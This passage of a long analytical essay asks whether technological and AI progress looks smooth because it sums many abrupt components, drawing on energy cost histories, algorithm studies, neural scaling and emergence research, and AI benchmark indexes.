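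Each row in the table also combines many inventions. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) links specific innovations to changes in the cost of whole solar systems. According to pv magazine, it identifies 81 innovations since 1970, most of them from outside the solar industry. Santa Fe Institute's *Wide range of innovations contributed to costs of photovoltaic systems* puts the total fall in cost at over 99%. If all 81 had been equally important, each would have cut the cost by only about 5.5%. They surely were not, but the small figure makes it easier to see how the cost could fall so steadily.

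The same research group found that one component of complete solar energy systems improved slowly. MIT reports that "soft technology", the non-hardware part of an installation, contributed only 10% to 15% of the total decline in cost. It makes up a growing share of the remaining cost, which could slow further progress.

### Coal power and the shocks of the 1970s

The cost of coal-fired electricity depends on many components, but it has changed very unevenly. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the average US cost from 1882 to 2006 from eight variables, including the price of coal, the cost of building a plant and the interest rate.

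Between 1902 and 1970, the cost of a kilowatt-hour of coal-fired electricity fell by 90%. Higher thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that becomes electricity, accounted for 55% of the fall, and running plants closer to full capacity accounted for 26%. Then efficiency stopped improving at around 32–34%, and between 1970 and 2006 the cost rose by 57%. Almost 90% of that rise came from more expensive plants, partly because new laws required pollution controls.

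Most of the increase came early, when the cost rose by 131% between 1968 and 1978 and undid about 25 years of progress at the earlier rate. Higher coal prices alone would have raised it by 64%. McNerney and colleagues attribute the increase to several largely unrelated developments that happened at almost the same time. The oil embargo and the expectation of a miners' strike made coal more expensive, while pollution controls and high interest rates raised the cost of plants. Even unrelated shocks like these can easily coincide when there are so few components.

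The cost is also less diversified than the number of variables suggests. Fuel usually made up 50–65% of the total, capital 25–40%, and operation and maintenance the rest. With these shares, the total is about as diversified as one with slightly more than two equal parts.

McNerney and colleagues also found that the price of coal had fluctuated for over a century with no clear trend up or down, as expected for a traded commodity. If plants became cheaper again, fuel would make up more and more of the cost, and total cost would follow the coal price. Fuel would then be like the bottleneck in the theoretical model that McNerney also worked on, except that it isn't improving at all. McNerney and colleagues add that a new requirement, such as lower pollution, can change a product's costs abruptly and raise the cost of several components at once.

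### Algorithms for one problem

The speed of algorithms for a single well-defined problem, such as sorting a list, is close to a metric with one component. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "families", each made up of algorithms that solve the same problem exactly. It counted an improvement when a new algorithm's worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, going from n² steps to n log n cuts the steps for a million items by a factor of about 50,000.

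Algorithms improved in large, rare steps. The average algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. One of the biggest changes was in finding the best search tree, a way of arranging data for quick lookup. The simplest method takes exponential time, so it soon becomes impractical as the tree grows. In 1971, Donald Knuth cut the number of steps to about n³, and Hu and Tucker cut it to about n log n the same year. By contrast, the speed of computer chips rose smoothly over decades.

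The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It doesn't count an advance that makes an algorithm three times faster at every problem size, so it misses smaller gains between the jumps. Sherry and Thompson checked whether ignoring such constant factors distorts the total gain. In the algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the exact number of computational steps, the improvement from the first algorithm to the last was nearly the same with or without constant factors. But this doesn't show how progress went in between.

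The size of each step also depends on the problem size the analyst picks. For finding the nearest neighbour of a point, the total gain is 15-fold with a hundred items and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of a thousand items and by 28% a year for problems of a billion.

An average over all the families would improve more often than any single family, but still not very smoothly. The 163 improvements came over about eight decades, or roughly two a year. Most of the total gain would still come from the few families that went from exponential to manageable running times, much as a few very large firms dominate fluctuations in GDP.

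Software that people use in practice seems to improve more gradually. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) found that improvements tended to be incremental and formed a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The smooth curve fits the hypothesis, because practical programs combine many techniques and benefit from small gains that Sherry and Thompson leave out.

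Training a language model combines even more components. The online discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress* quotes a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and co-authors, who used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is an average over eleven years, so it doesn't show whether the gains came evenly or in a few bursts.

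### Do citations measure the size of an advance?

In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, Hanson argues that most innovation consists of many small advances and only occasionally a bigger one. He adds that big insights usually need many small ones before they work, which spreads out their effect.

Hanson's most concrete evidence is citation data. The most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations, and the pattern is almost the same across fields. If one divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for most disciplines fall on the same curve. Hanson takes this as a sign that fields hardly differ in how lumpy they are.

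That conclusion depends on citations measuring the size of an advance, and Hanson has noted that they might instead depend on its rank within its field. Suppose the best three advances in one field improve performance by 10%, 9% and 8%, and the best three in another improve it by 10,000%, 5% and 4%. If researchers cite the best advance most and the second best next, both fields produce the same citation curve. Hanson thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields.

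Citation habits are another reason for doubt. Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more, partly because people find them through other papers. This could produce similar curves in every field, regardless of how large the advances were.

Patents offer a partial check. *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compared 28 technologies and found that those whose patents received more citations within three years improved faster. The correlation was 0.76, so early citations accounted for about 58% of the variation in speed. This suggests that citations reflect something about real progress. But the correlation is based on differences between the averages of technologies, and Hanson's curve appears only after dividing by the average. The correlation also doesn't show whether the most cited patent in a technology was its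 biggest advance. A fast-moving technology may also collect early citations simply because inventors file many new patents that cite recent ones.

A better test would compare the citations of each advance with the improvement it caused. The algorithms Sherry and Thompson studied would suit this test, because one can calculate each improvement for a given problem size.

Hanson also mentions more direct evidence, the performance of the best locomotive at each time since about 1800. He recalls that the curve is not exactly smooth, but its biggest jumps are a small fraction of the total. This is a counterexample to the idea that records must be jumpy, though a locomotive has many components.

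However, researchers who have measured steps directly have found large differences between technologies. The yearly shocks to the cost of 53 products look roughly normal, while some algorithm families made nearly all their progress in one or two steps. Part of this gap comes from comparing average costs with records. But algorithm families also differ widely on the same measure, which is some of the evidence that Hanson asked for. The nearly identical citation curves may therefore reflect how researchers cite more than how technologies improve.

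## Machine learning experiments on abrupt skills and smooth averages

Historical series rarely show when each component of a technology improved. Small neural networks allow a more controlled test, because a researcher can build a task from a known number of skills, track the network's progress on each one and compare it with the total. The researcher can then change the number of skills or their difficulty and repeat the experiment.

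The total is usually the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are. For a language model, it is the average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Scaling means training larger networks, or training on more data or for longer. Loss tends to fall smoothly with scale, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual formula:

loss = floor + A ÷ scale^α

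Scale can be model size, data or computing power. The exponent α is small in many experiments with language models. If α is 0.083, as in one experiment below, and the floor is zero, a tenfold increase in model size cuts the loss by only 17%.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Performance on particular tasks often looks much less smooth than the loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones scored far above it, and called such abilities emergent. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to do better.

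"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports one case that is awkward for the hypothesis because it is a broad average. The MMLU benchmark averages 57 tests on subjects such as mathematics, history and law. Models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. If the 57 scores had improved independently, the average should have risen gradually. But the comparison has no models between about 10 billion and 70 billion parameters, so it can't show how steep the rise was.

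In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that much of the suddenness comes from the scoring. A sum with a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, so steady gains in accuracy per digit appear as a late, steep rise in the score.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two arithmetic tasks. Performance on the longer answers jumped as model size increased when only fully correct answers counted, but it improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance. Its accuracy had looked like zero because the original test had too few questions to measure a very low success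 rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had listed there appeared under two of its 39 metrics, both of which score answers as all or nothing. That figure alone is weak evidence, because the most widely used metrics would supply most of the examples anyway. In a better test, LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions disappeared when they scored the probability it gave to each option instead of only its top choice. They also created jumps on purpose. Small image-recognition networks that improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the score required them to get several images in a row right.

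Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They also had no access to some of the models in Wei's examples, including Gopher and Chinchilla, two of the models behind the MMLU result. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) later tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) on MMLU and a similar benchmark, C-Eval. Accuracy and two smoother measures, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score, all began to improve once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

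Averaging can even produce a sudden rise by itself. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on easy questions rose, fell and then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two curves at first cancelled out, so the average stayed flat until performance on easy questions began to improve again, when it rose sharply. The rule that averages are smoother than their parts assumes that the parts don't offset each other for a while and then stop doing so.

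Even when a smoother score is available, the all-or-nothing score is the relevant one for many purposes. An accountant, for example, has no use for a sum with four correct digits out of five. For the hypothesis, though, the useful question is whether single skills still appear suddenly when researchers measure them on a continuous scale.

### Smooth loss as a sum of abrupt skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many skills that a network either has or lacks. They call these skills quanta. Their derivation has three steps:

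1. Rank the skills by how often a prediction needs them, and suppose that the kth skill's frequency is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).
2. Suppose that the network learns the most common skills first, and that each one removes the same amount of error from the predictions that need it.
3. Add up the frequencies of the skills still missing after n skills. The sum is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the avoidable loss follows a power law.

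If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills learned, n, grows in proportion to network size, and loss falls as a power law in size with exponent α. The exponent for training time is smaller, α/(α+1), because rare skills take longer to learn.

They tested the idea on a task made of 500 subtasks. In each, the network received 100 random bits and had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The three bits differed between subtasks, and the subtasks' frequencies followed the power law with α set to 0.4. On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. Since the drops came at different times, the total loss fell smoothly.

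The curve is lumpy at first, when one skill removes a third of the loss, and becomes smooth once the network has learned the big skills. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the tenth 1.4% and the hundredth 0.05%. By the share-of-squares rule used earlier for firms and cost components, 500 subtasks this unequal are only as diversified as about seven equal ones. In the formula, the nth skill removes about α/n of the remaining avoidable loss, which is 4% for the tenth skill and 0.4% for the hundredth.

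Real language models fit this picture less clearly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model, with 6.4 billion parameters, did not fit the curve. Loss on some tokens dropped at one model size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, which the researchers attribute to those tokens needing several skills.

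The theory is hard to refute because an abrupt curve counts as one skill and a gradual curve counts as several. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume a smooth underlying process, and that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one model of each size. They also tried to identify the skills directly by grouping 10,000 predictions according to which parameters they depended on. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 the theory predicts. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match supports the theory only loosely.

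### A proof for a simple network

Michaud's derivation assumes that skills arrive one by one. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that this happens in a simple network under ordinary training. The network has a single hidden layer. It is trained on each example once, and all its parameters are adjusted after every example. The inputs are long lists of random numbers, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of P functions, each of which represents a skill. Each function depends on one direction, which is a particular combination of the input numbers.

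To learn a skill, one of the network's neurons has to line up with the skill's direction. Write u for the square of the match between them, which is 1 when they are fully aligned. While u is small, it grows roughly as follows for one type of function:

u(t) = 1 ÷ (1/u(0) − 8at)

Here t is training time and a is the skill's weight. If u starts at 0.001, it reaches only 0.002 halfway through the wait, 0.01 after 90% of it and 0.1 after 99%. The loss barely moves until the end and then drops. The wait is inversely proportional to a, so a skill with half the weight takes twice as long.

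The power law then depends on how the weights vary. Suppose the pth skill has a weight proportional to 1/p^β, with β greater than ½:

- The network learns it after a time proportional to p^β.
- Learning it lowers the loss by an amount proportional to its squared weight, 1/p^(2β).
- The skills still missing at that point add up to a loss proportional to 1/p^(2β−1).
- Expressed in terms of time, the loss is proportional to 1/t^((2β−1)/β).

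The simulation used 1,024 skills and a β of 0.8. At that β, the tenth skill takes about 6 times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth about 40 times as long. Doubling the training time cuts the remaining loss by about 40%. The separate drops in loss blended into a smooth curve with a slope close to the prediction. The curve levels off because a network can learn only about as many skills as it has neurons.

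The condition on β keeps the total loss finite as the number of skills grows. A power law also requires many skills whose weights span a wide range. Ren and colleagues point out that if the weights differ only by a constant factor, the learning times are too close together to produce a power law. So a metric can have thousands of components and still not follow a power law because the components are too similar.

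The proof shows that this mechanism can work, but not that language has the required structure. Ren and colleagues assumed a problem made of many skills with perpendicular directions, so that learning one skill doesn't help with another. Other mechanisms also produce smooth curves. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares Michaud's model with a "Domino" model, in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time. Both give power laws, though with different exponents. A smooth loss curve alone is therefore not enough to determine how the underlying skills were learned.

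### Looking for jumps in language models

Experiments by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) address part of Michaud's worry about noise. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, they studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each size that started from different random numbers. One task was to repeat a pattern from earlier in the text.

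Within a run, the probability the model gave to the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain this jump. The timing of the jump varied widely between runs. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs at 160 and 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. As with Muth's random search, an average over many runs improves gradually even though each run jumps.

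These tests mostly used a single example per task, and most checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so "abrupt" here means within about 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Progress can also build up without affecting the score. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually developed useful internal features before suddenly mastering the whole task. Gradual changes inside a network can thus produce a jump in one skill, and many such jumps can produce a smooth total.

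Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for jumps that a smooth curve hides. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of each answer. When they grouped the digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups matched the digit's position (units, tens and so on) fairly well. But no group matched the skill of carrying a 1 from the previous column. Even in the group with the most carries, only 51% of the digits involved one.

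They then split the loss further. Training moves a network's parameters in many directions at once, and their method estimates how much each direction contributes to the change in loss on each digit. When they grouped the digits by these contributions, one group was 97% carries. They also found "hidden breakthroughs", which begin after the ordinary loss curve has flattened, in 35.5% of the groups, but found none without the split. A model about four times larger, trained on Wikipedia, gave similar results for points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

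The carrying result is good evidence that an average can conceal a distinct skill. The 35.5% figure is weaker evidence of jumps. The researchers date a breakthrough to the moment when a group's curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The figure therefore measures how often that moment came late, not how sharp the change was.

Any smooth curve can also be divided into jagged pieces that add up to it, so the pieces need some independent meaning, which carrying has. The loss on digits that involve carrying still stayed fairly smooth, so someone who watched only the network's answers might not have noticed a breakthrough. The experiments covered only small models because the method takes a lot of computation.

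### Skills that need every ingredient

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied skills that combine other skills, using a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small. The model saw four of the eight combinations in training, and the researchers tested whether it could draw the other four.

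The model learned combinations that differed from a training example in one property after about 20 passes through the data. The small blue triangle, which differed from every training example in at least two properties, appeared suddenly after about 40. Each picture's score was the product of the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were right. Adding the three probabilities instead made progress look smooth. The model had learned shape and size early but had trouble with blue until late, because most of the training images were red, so the combined skill appeared only when it learned colour.

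Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. If a skill needs n ingredients, and the network has a chance p of learning each missing ingredient at every step, the chance that it has them all after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p at 5%, the numbers are:

| Ingredients needed | Steps until 10% chance | Steps until 50% chance | Steps until 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 45 |
| 10 | 31 | 53 | 89 |
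| 100 | 74 | 97 | 134 |

Needing more ingredients mainly delays the skill. The skill goes from unlikely to likely over about 60 steps with either 10 or 100 ingredients, which is no faster than with one. The change looks more sudden with more ingredients because it follows a longer period without visible progress. This gradual change is in the probability across many runs. In any one run, the skill appears in a single step, when the last ingredient arrives.

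The pattern held only partly on photographs of faces, where the properties were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model produced one new combination before it had mastered its training examples, which the researchers attribute to an imbalance of men and women in the data. They compare their small models to laboratory mice and warn against applying the results directly to large models.

Language models seem to learn in a similar order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them. But according to *Coupled Scaling* (2026), which reanalysed their data, the order also depends on the score at which researchers count a task as learned and on how fast each curve falls. The order can also follow from how the tasks are defined, since a model can hardly pass a composite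 task before it passes a component included in that task.

### What breaks the smoothing

A total that combines only a few skills improves unevenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a small network to produce 16 output bits, each depending on three of 16 input bits. The total loss showed long plateaus and sharp drops, because each drop came from learning one output, about a sixteenth of the task.

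The 16 outputs were equally hard, yet the network learned them at different times and in a different order in each run, so chance can spread out the learning of equally hard skills. With hundreds of such skills instead of 16, the total would probably be smooth, but it would be S-shaped, with most of the progress in one stretch of training. A power law, which keeps falling over many orders of magnitude, requires skills of very different sizes.

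The smoothness of an average depends on when its components improve, as well as how many there are. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) compares two versions of the language model BERT. The standard version improved at using short and long stretches of context at the same time, and its loss dropped visibly. In the other version, the researchers suppressed a structure that the network normally uses for grammar. The same kinds of improvement then came one after another, and the loss declined much more gradually. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the researchers saved fewer checkpoints around the standard version's drop in loss, which could make separate improvements look simultaneous.

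Supplying a prerequisite that many skills share can make a model learn them earlier and at about the same time. In Baherwani's networks, the prerequisite was attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens affect the next prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns that the Pythia models used just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the gain. When they gave the 16-output network the correct pattern from the start, it learned the whole task almost immediately, in what looked like a single drop. The 16 separate delays seen without this help had all come from the time needed to learn the right attention pattern.

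Something similar might explain the sudden rise in the MMLU average. All 57 tests use the same multiple-choice format, so a model that can't handle the format would score at chance on every subject, even if it could answer the same questions in another format. Nobody in this debate seems to have tested that explanation. If it is right, MMLU had far fewer than 57 independent components when scores first rose, and may have had many more later.

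### From training runs to technology in general

These experiments confirm that a total can fall smoothly while its parts jump, if there are many parts, they improve at different times and no single one is too large. The same should hold for any technology whose parts meet these conditions. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, draws a parallel between factories and neural networks. Both follow power laws, factories in the number of units made and neural networks in data or computing power. He argues that a power law arises when the learner faces a "heavy tail" of rare situations. If all situations were alike, the curve would be exponential.

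On that view, costs in a factory might fall as workers solve the common problems first and the rare ones later. McNerney's model produces the same kind of curve from random search and a bottleneck, so we can't tell from the shape of a cost curve which explanation is right. But in McNerney's model, a few hard-to-improve components should account for most of the remaining cost, whereas in a factory version of Michaud's model it would come from many small, rare problems.

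These experiments plot loss against training steps or model size, not calendar time, so a curve that is smooth against size can still jump when plotted against years. With the Pythia exponent of 0.083, a company that makes its largest model ten times larger every two years would cut the loss by 17% each time. If it instead made one model a hundred times larger, a deliberate leap in size like the Great Eastern, the loss would fall by 32% in one release and be two years ahead of its trend. The curve against size would be the same in both cases.

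The experiments also hold the training method fixed, while much of the progress in any technology comes from new methods. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggest that better training data and design changes may explain the difference. A curve from one family of models would not have predicted it.

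Another difference is that a network can often add a skill without redesigning the others, as in Ren's proof, where the skills don't interfere. The experiments therefore leave out the interactions between parts that slow progress in McNerney's model, so they probably make smooth progress look easier than it is for machines.

Finally, the loss weights each skill by how often it helps predict the training text. In Michaud's model, a skill that helps with one prediction in a million accounts for only about a millionth of the avoidable loss. Learning it would not visibly change the loss curve, even if that skill mattered most to users.

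## AI progress on single tasks and on broad indexes

Language models allow a more direct test of the hypothesis because researchers have scored many of them on the same tasks. David Owen of Epoch AI ran such a test in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted curves relating the scores of eleven model architectures to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and extrapolated them to models with ten times more compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. The individual-task predictions were still clearly better than chance.

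Averaging therefore cut the error to about a third. BIG-Bench Hard combines 23 tasks, so averaging would have cut the error to about a fifth if the tasks' errors were independent and similar in size. By the formula for correlated components, a correlation of only 0.07 between those errors would explain the difference. This is good evidence that averages are smoother than single tasks, but only when performance is plotted against compute. That curve already includes the effect of more compute on all the tasks at once.

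In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. When they held out results at random, the predictions explained over 95% of the variation. When they held out whole model families and whole tasks together, the figure fell to 86%. Tasks that Wei had listed as emergent were almost as predictable as the rest, with 94% of the variation explained compared with 95%.

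These percentages make jumps look more predictable than they are. With a random split, the network can often interpolate, for example by predicting a model's score with two worked examples from its scores with one and three. One of the most predictable tasks was a type of arithmetic known for sudden jumps in performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included other models that had made the same jump. Forecasters have no such data for a jump that no model has made yet. Results were also harder to predict for larger models, which are the ones that matter for forecasting.

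Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how much benchmarks have in common. They compared 77 models on eight benchmarks, covering subjects from common sense to programming, and looked for the few dimensions that best explain the differences between models. One dimension, close to an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three together explained about 97%.

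If changes over time followed the same pattern, an average of the eight benchmarks would keep about 89% of the spread of a single one, compared with 35% if the benchmarks were independent. But the 80% figure includes the steady improvement that comes with more compute, so it overstates how closely sudden changes are linked. Owen's low correlation and this high one are compatible if benchmarks share a trend with compute but deviate from it mostly independently.

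### How a broad index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between models over only a short stretch of AI progress, because weaker models all score near zero and stronger ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks to get around this, using a method that became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each of about 200 models a number for capability. It gives each benchmark a number for difficulty and another for slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score follows an S-curve that depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

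The index is smoother than any one benchmark for the same reason that an average over tasks of many lengths is smoother than a test of only long tasks. Models approach the maximum score on easy benchmarks while still scoring near zero on hard ones. The method also assumes a common factor, meaning that one number is enough to describe a model. If a model improved sharply on a few benchmarks and not at all on the rest, the index would show a modest gain and hide the unevenness.

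The index rose by about 0.6 units a year among models that set a new record, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Those two models came out about five months apart in 2025, so OpenAI's line of general models gained roughly a year's worth of progress in that time. The record did not rise that fast, because models stronger than GPT-4.5 had appeared in between.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a simpler method, a weighted average of nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. Four tests have a weight of 15% each, three have 10% and two have 5%, so by the share-of-squares rule the index is about as diversified as one with eight equal parts.

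Several of the nine tests are all-steps metrics. For example, a model gets credit for a question about a long document only if its answer meets every criterion, and a code change scores zero if it fails any essential check. Averaging such tests smooths progress only if models reach their thresholds at different times.

The firm also replaces tests that have become too easy. In January 2026 it replaced three, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. A minor update in August, which mainly changed the AI graders, raised scores slightly and left the rankings largely unchanged, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

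Version 5, from October 2026, was a major revision. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) that the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, grew from 3 points to 12 when the tests changed. The new tests also reversed the order of some leading models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra next. Under version 5, GPT-6 Astra was eight points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

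Raschka (2026), a machine learning researcher who tracks the index, warns that differences between versions of the index may reflect the tests as well as the models. A chart that joined the versions would contain jumps and drops unrelated to AI progress. Artificial Analysis introduced a separate Progress Index to compare models over longer periods, which puts the main models since November 2022 on one scale.

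### The biggest steps in the index

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59 on version 5, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Google released Carbon only two weeks after making Argon widely available, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 58. Carbon therefore raised the record by only one point.

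The next record was a larger step. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported a score of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, six points above Carbon and sixteen above the 49 that Tom's Hardware gives for Fable 5.1. In both cases the record rose much less than the company's own scores, as Grace expected when she compared the fastest Volkswagen with the fastest car. The tests were the same, so the smoothing came from the number of rival companies.

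Nobody can yet say with confidence how many months of progress these steps represent. Version 5 came out the same week as Carbon, so it had no past trend to compare them with. Earlier versions don't provide one, because a three-point gap on the old tests could be a twelve-point gap on the new ones.

Averaging over tests does little to reduce steps like these, because the same neural network is tested on all nine, so a new model can change every score at once. In a power plant, by contrast, a better turbine does not make the concrete cheaper, and the owner can adopt the two improvements in different years.

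The common factor does not fully determine how a model scores on each test, because models also differ in what they are good at. Carbon had the top score on only four of the nine tests and trailed several rivals on knowledge work. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led one of the coding tests with 67%, even though its overall score was only 46. Averaging across tests removes some of this variation.

Spending is another common factor, because users can set how much effort many models put into a task. IT之家 reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. That gain, from one model on one day, is more than twice the gap between Argon and Carbon. A record on the index therefore depends on the model and on how much computing the tester pays for.

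### Two pictures of task length

METR's time horizons, another broad summary of AI progress, are based mostly on software engineering and research tasks. They show success rates falling steeply as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a fourfold increase in task length lowered the success rate from 80% to 50%. If success always falls this steeply, a better model moves a narrow band of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success, and AI would become useful almost at once to workers whose tasks lie in that band.

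Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, call this picture "crashing waves" and argue that most text-based work does not follow it. The MIT FutureTech researchers started from a US Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. They had GPT-5 write realistic examples of these tasks, collected replies from 41 AI models, and asked people with experience in each occupation to rate the replies from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. The raters also estimated how long each task would take a person. In total, the researchers collected 60,845 ratings across 6,648 tasks.

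Raters accepted 60% of the replies overall. At that rate, success was only about 6.6 percentage points lower for tasks ten times longer. On the fitted curve, models succeed on about 63% of one-hour tasks and 53% of forty-hour tasks.

Both groups describe the relationship with a slope, the change in the logarithm of the odds of success when a task becomes ten times longer. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of −0.27 on their own data and −1.08 on METR's. This is what those slopes imply for a model that succeeds on 60% of tasks of some length:

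| Data | Slope | Tasks ten times shorter | Tasks ten times longer | Tasks a hundred times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, all models | −0.27 | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| METR, all models | −1.08 | 82% | 34% | 15% |
| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet only | −2.3 | 94% | 13% | 1% |

The last row follows from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two time horizons. METR's models range from very weak to strong, and a single curve fitted to all of them is flatter than the curve for any one model, which probably explains why the slope for one model is twice as steep as the combined one. The MIT data don't seem to have this problem, since individual models' curves were rarely steeper than the combined curve. The real gap between the two studies may therefore be closer to eightfold than fourfold.

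Newer models in the MIT data improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, the success rate of the leading models rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. By contrast, larger models' advantage over smaller ones was mostly on short tasks.

Steady gains in success rates can look explosive when plotted as task length. The leading models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and fell by only 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length. The length of task they could do at a fixed success rate therefore grew about 22-fold a year, doubling every 2.7 months. If success fell as steeply with task length as it does on METR's combined curve, the same yearly gain would double the task length only every nine or ten months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the speed of progress by the change in success rates.

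### The slope and the number of dependent steps

Mertens and colleagues offer one explanation of why slopes differ. They suppose that a task contains a chain of dependent steps, and that a fatal error in any of them ruins the result. The number of steps grows with the task's length T:

steps = N₀ × T^γ

N₀ sets how many steps a short task has, and γ (gamma) sets how fast that number grows with task length. A task ten times longer has ten times as many dependent steps if γ is 1, but only 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25. A longer market report, for example, may need much more reading but not a much longer chain of reasoning.

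The other half of the model is how far an AI gets before its first fatal error. This distance varies from one attempt to the next, and σ (sigma) measures how much it varies on a logarithmic scale. A model succeeds if it gets at least as far as the end of the chain. If the variation follows a particular bell-shaped curve, the logistic distribution, the slope is:

slope = −γ ÷ σ

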